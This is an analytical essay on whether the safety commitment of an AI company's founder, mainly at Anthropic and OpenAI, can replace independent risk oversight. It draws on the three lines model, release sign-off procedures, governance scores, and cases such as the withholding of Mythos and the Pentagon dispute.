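# Can a founder's commitment to safety replace independent risk oversight?

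## What risk oversight is, and what happens when a founder holds it

Risk oversight means checking whether a company understands the dangers it creates and keeps them within acceptable limits. It is independent when the people who do it neither run nor profit from the activity under review, can get the information they need, and have the power to act on what they find. Banks and airlines usually separate this work from the business. Oversight and business are less separate at Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI). Both companies began with the stated aim of making advanced AI safe and beneficial, and each now has a co-founder as chief executive, who has the main say over whether a new model is safe enough to release.

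Suppose a company has a model ready to release. Customers are waiting, computing capacity is reserved to serve them, and a late test result is worrying but inconclusive. The safety team asks for more time, which the finance chief expects would sharply reduce the quarter's revenue. The decision falls to someone who founded the company to make AI safe. Sharma (2026) described a similar scene in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, two days after Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, and asked whether a delay could go ahead if the chief executive objected. People who trust committed founders instead picture the chief executive insisting on the delay.

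Tests often leave room for judgement in such a case. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet fully automate entry-level AI research, but added that ruling this out "requires assessments that are more subjective than we would like". It therefore matters what the people making those assessments stand to gain or lose from the answer.

Founder commitment here means a founder's sincere and lasting wish to put the safety mission before profit or growth. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's co-founder and chief executive, has described his own at some length. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the danger of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back when something looks wrong. A committed founder offers the willingness, and an overseer adds the requirement. Anthropic has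 recently shown some of this willingness. In *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Eadicicco (2026) reported on November 30 that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models to let safety and security measures keep up. Because Amodei announced the pause himself, it cannot show what would have happened if he had wanted to go ahead.

### The three lines model

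The three lines model is the usual scheme for deciding who checks whom. The Institute of Internal Auditors published a version in 2013 as the "three lines of defense" and revised it in 2020. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) describes how the model would work inside an AI company.

The first line is the people who build and sell the product. They also manage its risks, because they are closest to them. They estimate how likely and how severe the harms are, put safeguards in place, comply with the law, and tell the board how much risk remains. At a research lab, responsibility runs from the senior researcher who leads a project, through the heads of broader research areas, to the executive in charge of research or product development, typically the chief scientific officer or chief technology officer.

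Risk managers, lawyers and compliance staff make up the second line. They supply expertise that the builders lack, and they monitor and challenge how the builders handle risk. A chief risk officer leads the work and reports to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee, but everyone in the second line is still part of management. Schuett separates the first and second lines by decision power. For example, lawyers belong to the second line if they only advise, but to the first if they are themselves responsible for ensuring compliance.

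The third line is internal audit, a team that assesses the work of both the builders and the risk staff. It might audit a model or a policy, or bring in a red team, people who deliberately look for ways to make a system cause harm. Internal auditors work independently of management and report directly to the board, usually to an audit committee made up mainly of non-executive directors. These directors work part-time and get most of their information from executives, so the auditors give them a second source. The board can then act on what it learns, up to replacing the chief executive. Outside auditors and regulators are even further removed from management. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) focuses on this third line alone and lists another use for it, as a contact point for whistleblowers.

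In 2022 Schuett found that the big technology companies had internal audit teams that tended to neglect AI's risks to society, and that medium-sized labs such as OpenAI and DeepMind usually had no such teams. Schuett advised the large companies to add AI to their auditors' work and the labs to appoint auditors, even if only one at first.

The model is popular, but Schuett could find no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. In a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal audit professionals in 166 countries, 75% of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it. The closest evidence on whether it works covers only internal audit. One survey of 37 chief auditors at multinational companies in Germany found that managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited ones, but the sample was small and the survey measured only perceived risk. Banks that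 had adopted versions of the model still had scandals and crises, though poor implementation might explain those.

Critics have also described how independent oversight fails. Risk staff can work so closely with the people who earn the money that they pick up their attitudes. They can also lack the skill to challenge those people, or not realise that they see only what the builders choose to show them. Extra layers can create false comfort, because the people in each layer assume that another layer is paying attention. These failures do not show that independent oversight is useless, but being standard practice is not enough to justify it, and a company can have all three lines on its organisation chart and get little from them.

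### Independence of position and independence of mind

People often confuse two kinds of independence. Independence of position depends on whom the overseer reports to, who sets the overseer's pay, and who can remove them. Independence of mind means weighing the evidence without leaning towards the convenient answer. An outsider can check independence of position from a reporting chart and a contract, but can't check independence of mind that way, so the people who write oversight rules mostly regulate position and hope that independence of mind follows.

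People in formally independent positions sometimes lack independence of mind. Schuett warns that senior management can capture an internal audit team, even one that formally answers to the board. The claim made for committed founders is that they can have independence of mind without any independence of position, because they care more about the mission than the money.

Anthropic applies a strict test of position to the outside experts who review its risk reports. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), or RSP, the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models, these reviewers may have no financial interest in Anthropic and no family member, partner or housemate there. The same limits apply to anyone above them in their own organisation's reporting chain, and a reviewing team should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for its income.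 No founder who is also chief executive could pass this test, and Anthropic does not apply it to its own, who approves the risk reports that the reviewers comment on.

Dual-hatting means that one person holds both a business role and the role of overseeing that business's risks. In its 2015 principles for the corporate governance of banks, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international banking standards, advised against dual-hatting for chief risk officers. Under this advice, the person who oversees a bank's risks should not also run a part of the bank that earns revenue. The reasoning applies even to honest bankers, because when one person holds both jobs, the person running the business no longer has to convince a separate risk officer.

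### Who signs off at Anthropic and OpenAI

Under version 3.4 of the RSP, which took effect on July 8, 2026, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering the models it has released and some that it uses only internally. Staff experts assess the risks and draft the report. Colleagues, and usually some trusted outsiders, criticise the draft. The report and the criticism then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the staff member responsible for carrying out the policy. They "make the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any plans for development or release that follow from it. They share the decision only afterwards with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of financially disinterested trustees that elects most of the board.

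The one exception is that the board and the trust must both approve the report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose much of the same risk anyway.

So the directors ordinarily learn of the decision after two executives have made it. Anthropic's filing with the securities regulator does not obviously change this. Sharma notes that the filing describes case-by-case decisions on releases and a board committee that "helps oversee" safety and security. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, that he had seen no explicit mandate for management to defer to the board on a release. The board also includes founders. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Dario Amodei is a director, and Daniela Amodei, the company's president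 and another co-founder, chairs the board.

That leaves the RSO as the check closest to the decision. The policy's procedure for approving Risk Reports has no tie-break if the RSO and the chief executive disagree, and on a natural reading either could block a report by withholding approval. It therefore matters a good deal who the RSO is. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* records that the commitment to appoint one dates from the first version of the policy, in 2023. The first RSO was Sam McCandlish, a co-founder and the chief technology officer. In October 2024 Anthropic announced that Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, would take over. The governance section of the current policy defines the RSO's duties but doesn't name the holder, so it doesn't show whether Kaplan still had the job in late 2026.

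Schuett puts the chief technology officer and the chief scientific officer at the top of the first line, as the executives ultimately responsible for what the company builds. Anthropic gave the job of approving releases on safety grounds first to one of these executives and then to the other, which is a textbook case of dual-hatting. Both men had also co-founded the company with the chief executive, whose decisions they were to share.

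A chief scientist does, however, understand the models better than a career risk officer would, and a co-founder can probably say no to another co-founder more easily than a new hire can. Besides giving approvals, the RSO reviews major contracts, sees that the policy gets enough resources, and receives reports of possible breaches. Anthropic has addressed one obvious conflict in that last duty by letting staff report to at least one executive who does not answer to the RSO, and by sending complaints about the RSO to at least one board member. But the officer who applies the policy and approves the results also helps propose changes to it and makes the judgement calls on what it means.

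OpenAI's counterpart to the RSP is the Preparedness Framework, under which an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards. As Stokel-Walker explains, co-founder and chief executive Sam Altman or his designee then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The framework also lets OpenAI's leadership decide without the group's participation. A Safety and Security Committee at the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company, can halt a release. OpenAI thus has a standing advisory group, whereas Anthropic has a second executive who must agree. Neither company requires the consent of anyone outside management before an ordinary release.

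### How the industry compares

Few AI companies have gone further on paper. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the published safety policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and the median was 18%. On risk governance, the part that deals with who decides and who checks, Anthropic scored 49% and OpenAI 35%, against a median of 20%. A company that copied the best governance provision found anywhere among the 12 would have reached 75%. The scores closest to independent oversight are these:

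| Criterion | Anthropic | OpenAI | Rest of the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive risk officer | 75% | 0% | No other company above 25% |
| Advisory committee on risk | 10% | 90% | No other company above 25% |
| Function that challenges management | 25% | 50% | Seven of the 12 at 10% or below |
| Internal audit | 25% | 0% | Microsoft highest, at 50% |
| Board risk committee | 25% | 90% | Naver also at 90% |
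| Oversight body outside the board | 75% | 0% | Google DeepMind at 10%, the others at 0% |

Anthropic's 75% score for a risk officer reflects the existence of the RSO and the duties of the post, but Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the RSO belongs to the first line or the second. An officer who approves releases looks more like first line under Schuett's test of decision power. The study's highest score for a dedicated risk officer went to a post that a founder with a research or engineering job filled until at least late 2024, and perhaps since.

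The scores measure what companies have written down, and a company with a thin document may have stronger practices than it has documented. The scores are also somewhat out of date. Most of the passages that Stelling and colleagues quote from Anthropic's policy predate its February 2026 rewrite, which changed some of the commitments as well as the documentation, and the board committee described in Anthropic's filing would presumably raise the company's 25% score. The gap in internal audit is harder to explain by these limitations. Seven of the 12 companies, including OpenAI and Meta, scored zero for this function, which most large companies in other industries already have.

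### What it would take for commitment to be a substitute

Under a strict definition, a founder's commitment to safety can replace an independent overseer if the company stops dangerous releases as often without the overseer as it did before. It is not enough for the founder to be sincere or for the company to be more careful than its rivals.

To stop a dangerous release, an overseer must meet three conditions. They must notice the danger, be willing to stop, and be able to make the stop hold against people who want to go ahead. Failure at any one of them is enough to let the release through. If $n$ is the chance of noticing, $w$ the chance of being willing once the danger is clear, and $h$ the chance that the stop then holds, the chance of stopping a dangerous release is

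$$s = n \times w \times h.$$

An example with invented numbers shows why the definition matters. Suppose a committed founder has a 70% chance of noticing a dangerous release, a 90% chance of being willing to stop it, and complete authority to do so, which gives $s = 0.7 \times 0.9 \times 1 = 0.63$. Suppose an independent overseer has an 80% chance of noticing and the same willingness, but only enough authority to stop the release half the time, which gives $s = 0.8 \times 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.36$. The founder is by far the better safeguard, but if their failures are unrelated, the two together stop $1 - (0.37 \times 0.64)$, or about 76%, of dangerous releases. Removing the overseer lets 37 in every hundred through instead of 24, so on these numbers the founder's commitment is not a substitute for independent oversight.

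The result depends heavily on the assumption that the failures are unrelated. If the overseer relies on the founder's staff for test results, both will tend to miss the same dangers, and the overseer adds less. If the overseer catches only what the founder would have caught anyway, removing the overseer lets no more dangers through. An overseer might even do harm, if the founder becomes less careful because somebody else is watching. The definition also leaves out the harm from false alarms. An overseer who blocked every release would stop all the useful ones as well as the dangerous ones.

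Nobody can measure these chances directly, since a danger that no one noticed leaves no record. The evidence has to come from what psychologists know about judgement, from other kinds of company, and from what the AI companies have done so far. People read that evidence in three ways. Some would trust the committed founder, because they think willingness to stop is the rarest of the three conditions and a founder has the knowledge and authority to meet the other two. Others would require independence, because they expect a founder's stake in the company to distort both what the founder notices and how willing they are to act on it. A third group would keep the founder's authority but add people with a separate view of the evidence and the power to stop a release when the founder will not.

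## The case for trusting committed founders

The main argument for trusting a committed founder is that they would be willing to stop work that looks unsafe. A company can hire good testers and write a veto into its policies, but these do little good if the person in charge would rather have the revenue.

Hardly anyone argues that a founder's commitment to safety can fully replace independent oversight. Anthropic's founders come closest, but they set up a trust to choose most of their board, so they presumably do not think good intentions are enough. They usually claim only that AI will be safer if people who worry about it run some of the leading companies. Still, their arguments and those of scholars who have defended founders in other industries together make a serious case for trusting committed founders.

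### What a founder brings

Founders of AI companies usually know the technology far better than a hired officer would. Kaplan (2023) told US senators in *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum* that the most serious dangers may appear only in models near human ability, so studying them takes an institution that can "both work with large models and prioritize safety". In 2019 several of Anthropic's founders worked out scaling laws, which let developers predict how much a model will improve as they make it larger. A career compliance officer would have to trust the people under review for much of this knowledge.

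Outsiders also tend to be late. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI can go from a toy to a "country of geniuses" in the several years that Congress can take to pass a law. Gadinis (2026), in *Berkeley Law professor*, wants Anthropic to monitor itself much better, but accepts that it understands its technology better than any regulator does.

All this is a good reason to include founders in release decisions, but a weaker reason to let them decide alone. The staff who tested a new model have much of the detailed knowledge about it, and an independent overseer could hire people with the same training. Building a system is also a different skill from looking for its flaws.

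A founder's decision to halt a launch is hard to reverse. A founder who is chief executive can order a delay directly, while a risk officer has to persuade the chief executive first. Sharma proposes that boards look for authority to pause, money to sustain the delay, and consequences for anyone who bypasses the rules, and suggests that the finance chief model a 90-day delay before each launch. A controlling founder can supply the authority and the money quickly. But the same founder can go ahead over everyone's objections, so this authority helps safety only to the extent that the founder is willing to use it.

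Control also protects a founder from investors. At an ordinary company, shareholders who disliked a costly delay could replace the chief executive. Anthropic's founders share a special class of stock that carries 50.1% of the vote on most shareholder matters, according to the company's prospectus. The law also helps them because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' money against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Gadinis cites *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*, a July 2026 ruling in which a Delaware court held that directors of traditional corporations, unlike PBC directors, must focus solely on shareholders' wealth.

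As Gadinis explained to the Associated Press in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Twitter's directors might have thought Elon Musk was the wrong person to police public debate, but his takeover offer was so high that refusing it would have breached their duties. Directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) would have had more room to refuse. However, neither the law nor the special share provides money for computing. A founder who needs new capital has to satisfy the people who supply it, whether or not they can vote.

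Anthropic's founders also chose their mission before there was much money in it. They left OpenAI and started a safety research company in 2021, which is some evidence that they wanted something other than wealth. Anthropic was worth around $4 billion when it first published its RSP in 2023, according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. By the time it sold shares to the public in November 2026, investors valued it at about $1.5 trillion, according to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026). The early choice is better evidence of what the founders wanted then than of what they will do now, with more than 300 times as much money at stake.

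### The case against the hired officer

Defenders of founders have reasons to doubt that the usual alternative, employing someone to check for risks, would work better. A compliance officer is paid to show that the company has met the rules. Rules for advanced AI are new and incomplete, so a model could satisfy all of them and still be dangerous. A founder who cares about the outcome would keep worrying after the rules were met, but the officer has no particular reason to.

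The officer's career incentives add to the problem. An officer who approves a release that goes badly can point to a complete file, but has no such defense for blocking one on a hunch that proves wrong. The safest course for the officer is therefore to ask for more documents and then approve. The officer also knows that the chief executive can dismiss an officer who becomes a nuisance. A company might end up with hundreds of pages of assessment without being any safer.

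These are real weaknesses, and studies of banks can partly show how often they undermine risk officers' work in practice. But because the threat of dismissal comes from the chief executive, it is at least as good a reason to take away the chief executive's power to fire the officer as to do without the officer. Paperwork is also useful, because a written assessment gives other people something to check, unlike a founder's private judgement.

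### Stewardship theory and the founder's vision

*Toward a Stewardship Theory of Management* (Davis, Schoorman and Donaldson, 1997) gives a theoretical basis for trusting managers. It was a response to agency theory, in which managers are self-interested and owners must watch them or reward them for doing what the owners want. A steward, by contrast, gets more satisfaction from serving the organisation than from serving personal interests. Davis and his colleagues argued that people are more likely to act as stewards if the work itself motivates them and they identify with the organisation. Monitoring such people closely can backfire, because they feel distrusted and have less reason to take responsibility.

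Committed founders fit the description well, since few people identify with a company as strongly as those who started it. But Davis and colleagues did not claim that all managers are stewards. In their model, the owner and the manager each choose how to treat the other, and they do best if both choose stewardship. If the owner trusts a manager who turns out to be self-interested, the manager exploits that trust, and if the owner polices a steward, the steward becomes frustrated. So an owner needs some way to tell which kind of manager the company has. When misplaced trust could lead to a catastrophe, frustrating a good steward seems a much less serious mistake.

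Stewardship theory also does not fully address AI safety, because a steward is loyal to the organisation, and protecting the public may sometimes require acting against the organisation's interests. A founder's devotion to Anthropic or OpenAI could make it hard for them to believe that the world would be better off if the company fell behind. The financial results of founder-led firms cannot show whether founders would put the public first, because those results measure how well founders serve shareholders.

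Goshen and Hamdani, two law professors, defended founder control on different grounds in *Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision* (2016). They argued that entrepreneurs value control because it lets them pursue a strategy they expect to beat the market even when investors doubt it, either because investors lack the founder's information or because they have the same information and disagree. Investors who could remove the founder whenever they lost patience would end some good strategies before anyone could see them work. But investors also need protection from a founder who uses control to enrich himself, so the law has to balance that protection against the founder's freedom to pursue the strategy.

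This might apply to a safety delay, which looks like a bad quarter from outside. The founder may be unable to explain the reason for the delay without publishing details that would help an attacker. A founder with control can go ahead with the delay without first persuading others.

Goshen and Hamdani were writing about strategies for making money, though. Investors who buy into a founder's vision share in the gains, and can pay less for the shares if they dislike the founder's control. The people whom an unsafe model might harm have not agreed to any such exchange. And if outsiders cannot assess a founder's vision, they cannot tell whether it is good or bad, and the founder's control protects it either way.

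### Reading a costly act

Outsiders have to infer a founder's sincerity from what the founder does, and talk is cheap. A costly signal is an act that shows sincerity because an insincere person would not pay its price. Suppose that holding back a model costs a company $C$ in lost business and earns it $R$ in customers' trust, reputation and avoided lawsuits. Suppose also that the founder values the added safety at $V$, measured in the same money. A founder who cares only about profit holds the model back if $R > C$, while a committed founder does so if $R + V > C$. The act tells the two apart only when

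$$R < C < R + V.$$

Even then, it shows only that $V$ is larger than $C - R$, the net cost of the act. For example, if a delay cost 2 billion dollars and earned back 1.5 billion in goodwill, the founder would have shown a willingness to give up half a billion for safety, but not necessarily 100 billion. Defenders can reasonably reply that $V$ grows with the danger, so someone who makes a small sacrifice to prevent cyberattacks might make an enormous one to prevent a catastrophe. But that depends on the founder recognising that the catastrophe is coming.

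The losses and gains that matter are the ones the founder expected at the time, which outsiders can only estimate. The founder must also have accepted the loss by choice, because a loss that someone else imposes is no evidence of commitment. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend its two most powerful models, which no doubt cost the company money. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* (2026) points out that outsiders would have found this hard to distinguish from a pause that Anthropic had chosen.

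### Mythos and the founders' letter

In spring 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release and gave access only to selected organisations. Mythos was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, a skill useful to criminals. The founders describe this kind of restraint in their letter at the front of the October prospectus, writing that Anthropic kept back its most capable model until it had satisfactory safeguards, "forgoing substantial revenue and ceding ground to competitors".

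The passage that Gadinis quotes doesn't give a figure for the revenue. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, reported that Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, against $1.2 billion a year earlier, so its revenue grew more than thirteenfold whatever the restraint cost. Growth slowed in the third quarter and Anthropic struggled against OpenAI, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes this mainly to customers' dislike of several Claude models and the strength of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It is hard to say how much ground Anthropic lost because of its caution.

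The founders seem to have made the decision themselves. Under the RSP, such questions go to the chief executive and the RSO, and there is no sign that the board or the trust forced the decision. Defenders of founders have this kind of case in mind, where management had a valuable product, saw a danger and voluntarily held back.

But caution also served Anthropic's business. Gadinis says the company sells trust and predictability, mostly to large organisations such as banks, insurers and drugmakers. A bank would probably look for another supplier if its current one had just armed a wave of hackers. Gadinis contrasts this with xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which relies heavily on advertising and so has more to gain from a chatbot with few restraints. The same caution would therefore be a stronger signal from xAI than from Anthropic. Selective release also still let some important organisations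 use Mythos, and the founders expected to sell it more widely once the safeguards were ready. Withholding Mythos shows that they would accept a delay of some months that the company could easily afford.

An older example is in some ways better evidence. Singh (2026) recounts in *Anthropic* that the company's founders kept Claude from the public before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in 2022, because they feared starting a race. They have told investors that they would do the same again. Anthropic was then a small company with few customers, so it had little reputation to gain by waiting. The wait did not prevent a race, which OpenAI started, and in hindsight it may have lost Anthropic the lead in consumer AI. But nobody knew beforehand how popular ChatGPT would be, so the sacrifice the founders knowingly made was smaller.

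Investors read about this restraint in a document written to sell them shares. On Anthropic's website for the offering, the founders' letter appears first, followed by a roadshow video, financial highlights and information on how to take part. US securities law makes companies liable for material falsehoods in a prospectus, so the founders probably did hold a model back and lose some revenue as a result. The same reasoning doesn't extend to their choice of which events to recount or their use of the word "substantial". Google featured its motto "Don't Be Evil" prominently in its own 2004 prospectus, and the Associated Press notes that the motto was not binding.

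In *The MisAnthropic Statement* (2026), a coalition that includes the economist Oliver Hart and the computer scientist Judea Pearl accuses Anthropic of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public". The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced the statement on November 18, the day Anthropic priced its shares. Some signatories run AI companies and have their own reasons to dislike a rival's reputation for safety.

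The rest of the prospectus gives some reason to doubt the charge. Mowshowitz found that Anthropic plays down both the danger and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety there, and tries to sound as much as possible like a normal company. If investors simply loved sacrifice, the company would have no reason to play it down. The letter's admission could put off some investors, which makes the letter a little more credible, but those investors also read plenty of reassurance that the sacrifices would stay small.

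### The Pentagon's terms

Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense hurt the company in a way that it could less easily turn into sales. Its policies prohibit using its models for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused to give up these limits for the Pentagon, which then designated it a supply-chain risk, a label that can drive away other customers who do defence work. On August 27, 2026, a federal court in California ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026).

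Anthropic could not have counted on the court victory, which came months after it refused the military. Refusing also put the company in conflict with a government that could hurt it in many other ways. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* is sceptical about how Anthropic would govern a real halt, but it concludes that the company "paid a real and continuing price" and rejects the charge of hypocrisy.

The refusal brought some rewards. Anthropic spent the winter and spring as the darling of the AI boom and cast itself as the industry's moral conscience, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). By late July, its idiosyncrasies had strained its relations with developers, policymakers and partners. A founder interested only in profit might have bet that the admiration would be worth more than the government's goodwill, but that would have been a strange bet shortly before selling shares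 to the public. Of the acts considered here, the refusal is probably the best evidence that Anthropic's leaders will keep to a principle under pressure.

The refusal is evidence about a particular kind of decision, though. Anthropic had written down two forbidden uses and a customer asked for them, so nobody had to interpret an ambiguous test result to see the line. The refusal shows that the founders were willing to stop and had the authority to make that decision hold, but it did not test whether they would notice a danger in their own model. Refusing a customer is also easier in one respect than refusing to train the next model, because it left them free to keep building.

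### The 80% pledges

Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged to give 80% of their equity to philanthropic causes. Amodei set out the pledge in a January 2026 essay on AI's risks, where he wrote that "wealthy individuals have an obligation to help solve this problem" (quoted in Fore, 2026). By "this problem" he mainly meant the concentration of wealth. Canelakes reports that the pledges were worth about $112 billion at the offering price of $83 a share, which works out to an average of $16 billion per founder.

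If the founders keep their word, they will give up an enormous sum, but so far they have given up little of it. In its filing, Anthropic describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not settled the timing, the amounts or the recipients. Their share sales are also restricted for up to a year after the offering, so for now their wealth rises and falls with the share price, like any other shareholder's.

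Defenders might say that the pledges still weaken the founders' financial interest in a hasty release. If a delay cut the share price by 10% from $83, the founders' combined stake would lose about $14 billion, or about $2 billion each. Only $2.8 billion of that, or about $400 million each, would come from the part they mean to keep. Most people would still find a loss of that size hard to ignore.

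The other $11.2 billion would come out of the gifts, which a generous founder also cares about. Someone who plans to spend $16 billion on curing disease or reducing poverty has an unselfish reason to want the shares to rise, and may give in to it more easily than to greed. The pledges also don't reduce the founders' power. Sataua notes that a founder could give away 98% of a stake and still help decide how the special share votes. Taken at face value, the pledges show that the founders care less about personal wealth than most rich people do, but they don't commit the founders to stopping a model.

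### From a delayed launch to a long halt

Anthropic could afford a short delay. Mowshowitz calculates that it had $131 billion on hand in October 2026, and its third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion. Even if a 90-day halt eliminated a full quarter's revenue, most of the cash would remain. Anthropic could therefore afford Amodei's pause on general releases at the end of November, at least at first.

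Halting work on more capable models for a year or two would be a different kind of decision. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that the filing lists $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure, and Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, about six times its cash. The company made these commitments because it expected rapid growth. In Mowshowitz's reading, its core business plan is for AI to improve AI, and it tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. Many people who fear losing control of AI fear that step most, so the halt that mattered most for safety might also be the one the business was least likely to survive. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told the Associated Press that the real test comes "if and when the question of public benefit becomes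 costly", and the founders have so far given up nothing close to what such a halt would require.

The founders answer that a halt by one company would achieve little. Kaplan defended the loosening of the RSP in February 2026 by saying that unilateral promises to stop made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that Anthropic will not slow frontier AI development on its own. The founders may well be right, and someone who cared only about safety could agree with them. But a founder who cared only about winning would also keep building and give the same explanation.

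## The case for requiring independent oversight

Defenders of independent oversight can accept that a founder is sincere about safety and still want somebody else to check the work. They have five main reasons: people are poor judges of their own work, outsiders cannot tell whether a founder is sincere, one person's blind spots go uncorrected, founders leave or change their minds, and the people whom a model could harm deserve a say in its release. Only the second reason depends on doubting the founder, and even a sincere founder can't remove that doubt unless outsiders have some way to confirm the sincerity.

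Toner and McCauley (2024), both former OpenAI directors, argued in the Economist article *AI firms mustn’t govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI’s board* that if any company could have governed itself while developing advanced AI safely, it would have been OpenAI. It began as a non-profit with a mission to benefit all of humanity. When it needed capital, it created a for-profit subsidiary but left the non-profit's board in charge, with a mandate to uphold the mission. The two former directors judged that this arrangement failed and concluded that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives".

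Toner and McCauley draw their evidence from one company, OpenAI, where they had lost a dispute. OpenAI's board had the power to fire Sam Altman and did so in November 2023, but he returned within days. The experience is therefore evidence against relying on weak overseers at least as much as against trusting founders. This may be why Toner and McCauley asked governments to step in instead of only proposing a better board.

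### Judging one's own work

Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, argue that an AI company should not be the only judge of whether its system is safe enough, just as footballers do not referee their own matches. Having a referee is no insult to the players' honesty, because referees guard against cheating and also against honest players who see a tackle in their own side's favour. Even a sincere founder has usually chosen the research plan, hired the team and promised the product to customers, and experiments on judgement suggest that people with such a stake lean towards the convenient answer without noticing.

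In written testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, Toner (2024) said that there was no agreed scientific method for assessing the risks a model poses, and that companies had no clear idea how much testing was enough. She added that even companies trying hard to do the right thing have a strong incentive to move fast. At some of them, the launch date therefore determines how much safety work staff can do before release.

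A founder could reduce the problem by writing down, before testing begins, which results would stop the launch. That helps only if someone else decides how the rule applies to the results. Otherwise the founder can honestly conclude that a worrying result falls just outside it.

### Telling sincerity from performance

Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI, sued it for abandoning its mission. In the online publication ProMarket, corporate law scholar Roberto Tallarita used the case to ask how any AI company could make a believable promise about safety. OpenAI and Anthropic set up unusual structures to shield their boards from investors, but a shielded board can still drift from the mission. A contract can't prevent this, because nobody can specify in advance which chief executive to hire or how to weigh safety against revenue in unforeseen situations. The board has to keep its discretion, so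 a lot depends on its members' character, which is "hardly legible from the outside". Tallarita concludes that a company's commitment is credible only if outsiders have usable powers to enforce it and strong reasons to use them.

An example with invented numbers shows how slowly outsiders learn from a founder's good deeds. Suppose they think a founder is 70% likely to be sincere. The founder then delays a launch, which a sincere founder would do 90% of the time and an insincere one 60% of the time, because caution is also good for business. The chance that the founder is sincere rises to

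$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.9}{0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.6} \approx 0.78.$$

A second delay of the same kind would raise the probability that the founder is sincere to 84%. That might be enough for a customer choosing a supplier, but it leaves about one chance in six that the person guarding against a catastrophe doesn't really care about preventing it. A good way for a sincere founder to improve these odds is to accept an overseer who can stop a release, because an insincere founder would have more to lose from doing so.

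Anthropic's legal form gives the public little of the power Tallarita has in mind. Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, told TIME in 2024 that he knew of no way for the public to sue directors who neglected the company's mission. He called public benefit corporation status "a flexibility, not a mandate".

Some of Anthropic's harshest critics come from the AI safety community, to which many of its staff belong. They accuse its leaders of dropping safety promises when these became inconvenient, and say people should treat it as an ordinary AI company unless its governance becomes much stronger. Much of their case rests on executives' private statements to investors and officials, which outsiders cannot confirm or refute. The case is therefore weak evidence of bad faith, though it illustrates Tallarita's point about character.

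Two of the complaints have firmer support. Anthropic had some departing employees sign agreements not to criticise it. Co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged this in July 2024, saying that the practice conflicted with the company's mission, that Anthropic was removing the terms, and that it would not enforce them against anyone who wanted to raise safety concerns. The agreements matter because former employees are among the few people who can tell outsiders whether founders do what they say. The critics also call the Long-Term Benefit Trust weak. TIME found that Anthropic's incorporation documents, as of 2024, let a supermajority of shareholders rewrite the trust's rules without the trustees' consent. Anthropic explained this as a failsafe in case the structure had unexpected flaws.

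The company's broader answer has appealed partly to its character and partly to its structure. On the day its shares began trading, Amodei said that "an obsession with safety and public benefit" had been in Anthropic's DNA from the start, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Outsiders have little way to check that claim. In 2024 he had also pointed to the company's checks and balances, which is a better kind of answer because outsiders can at least examine them.

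### Blind spots and buried failures

Gadinis credits Anthropic with leading the industry in writing rules and with explaining its decisions clearly. He thinks its weak point is monitoring, which means finding and reporting its own failures, because people who discover a failure at their company often suppress it. Insiders knew about the failures well before outsiders did in each of his examples, which run from Equity Funding, a financial company that collapsed in 1973, to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2022.

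These examples are weaker evidence against trusting a sincere founder than they seem. Several involved outright fraud, and they became scandals because insiders hid something, so they can't show how often insiders speak up. But a sincere founder may be tempted to hide things too. Someone who believes the world is safer with their company in the lead has an unselfish reason to keep quiet about an incident if disclosing it would help a less careful rival.

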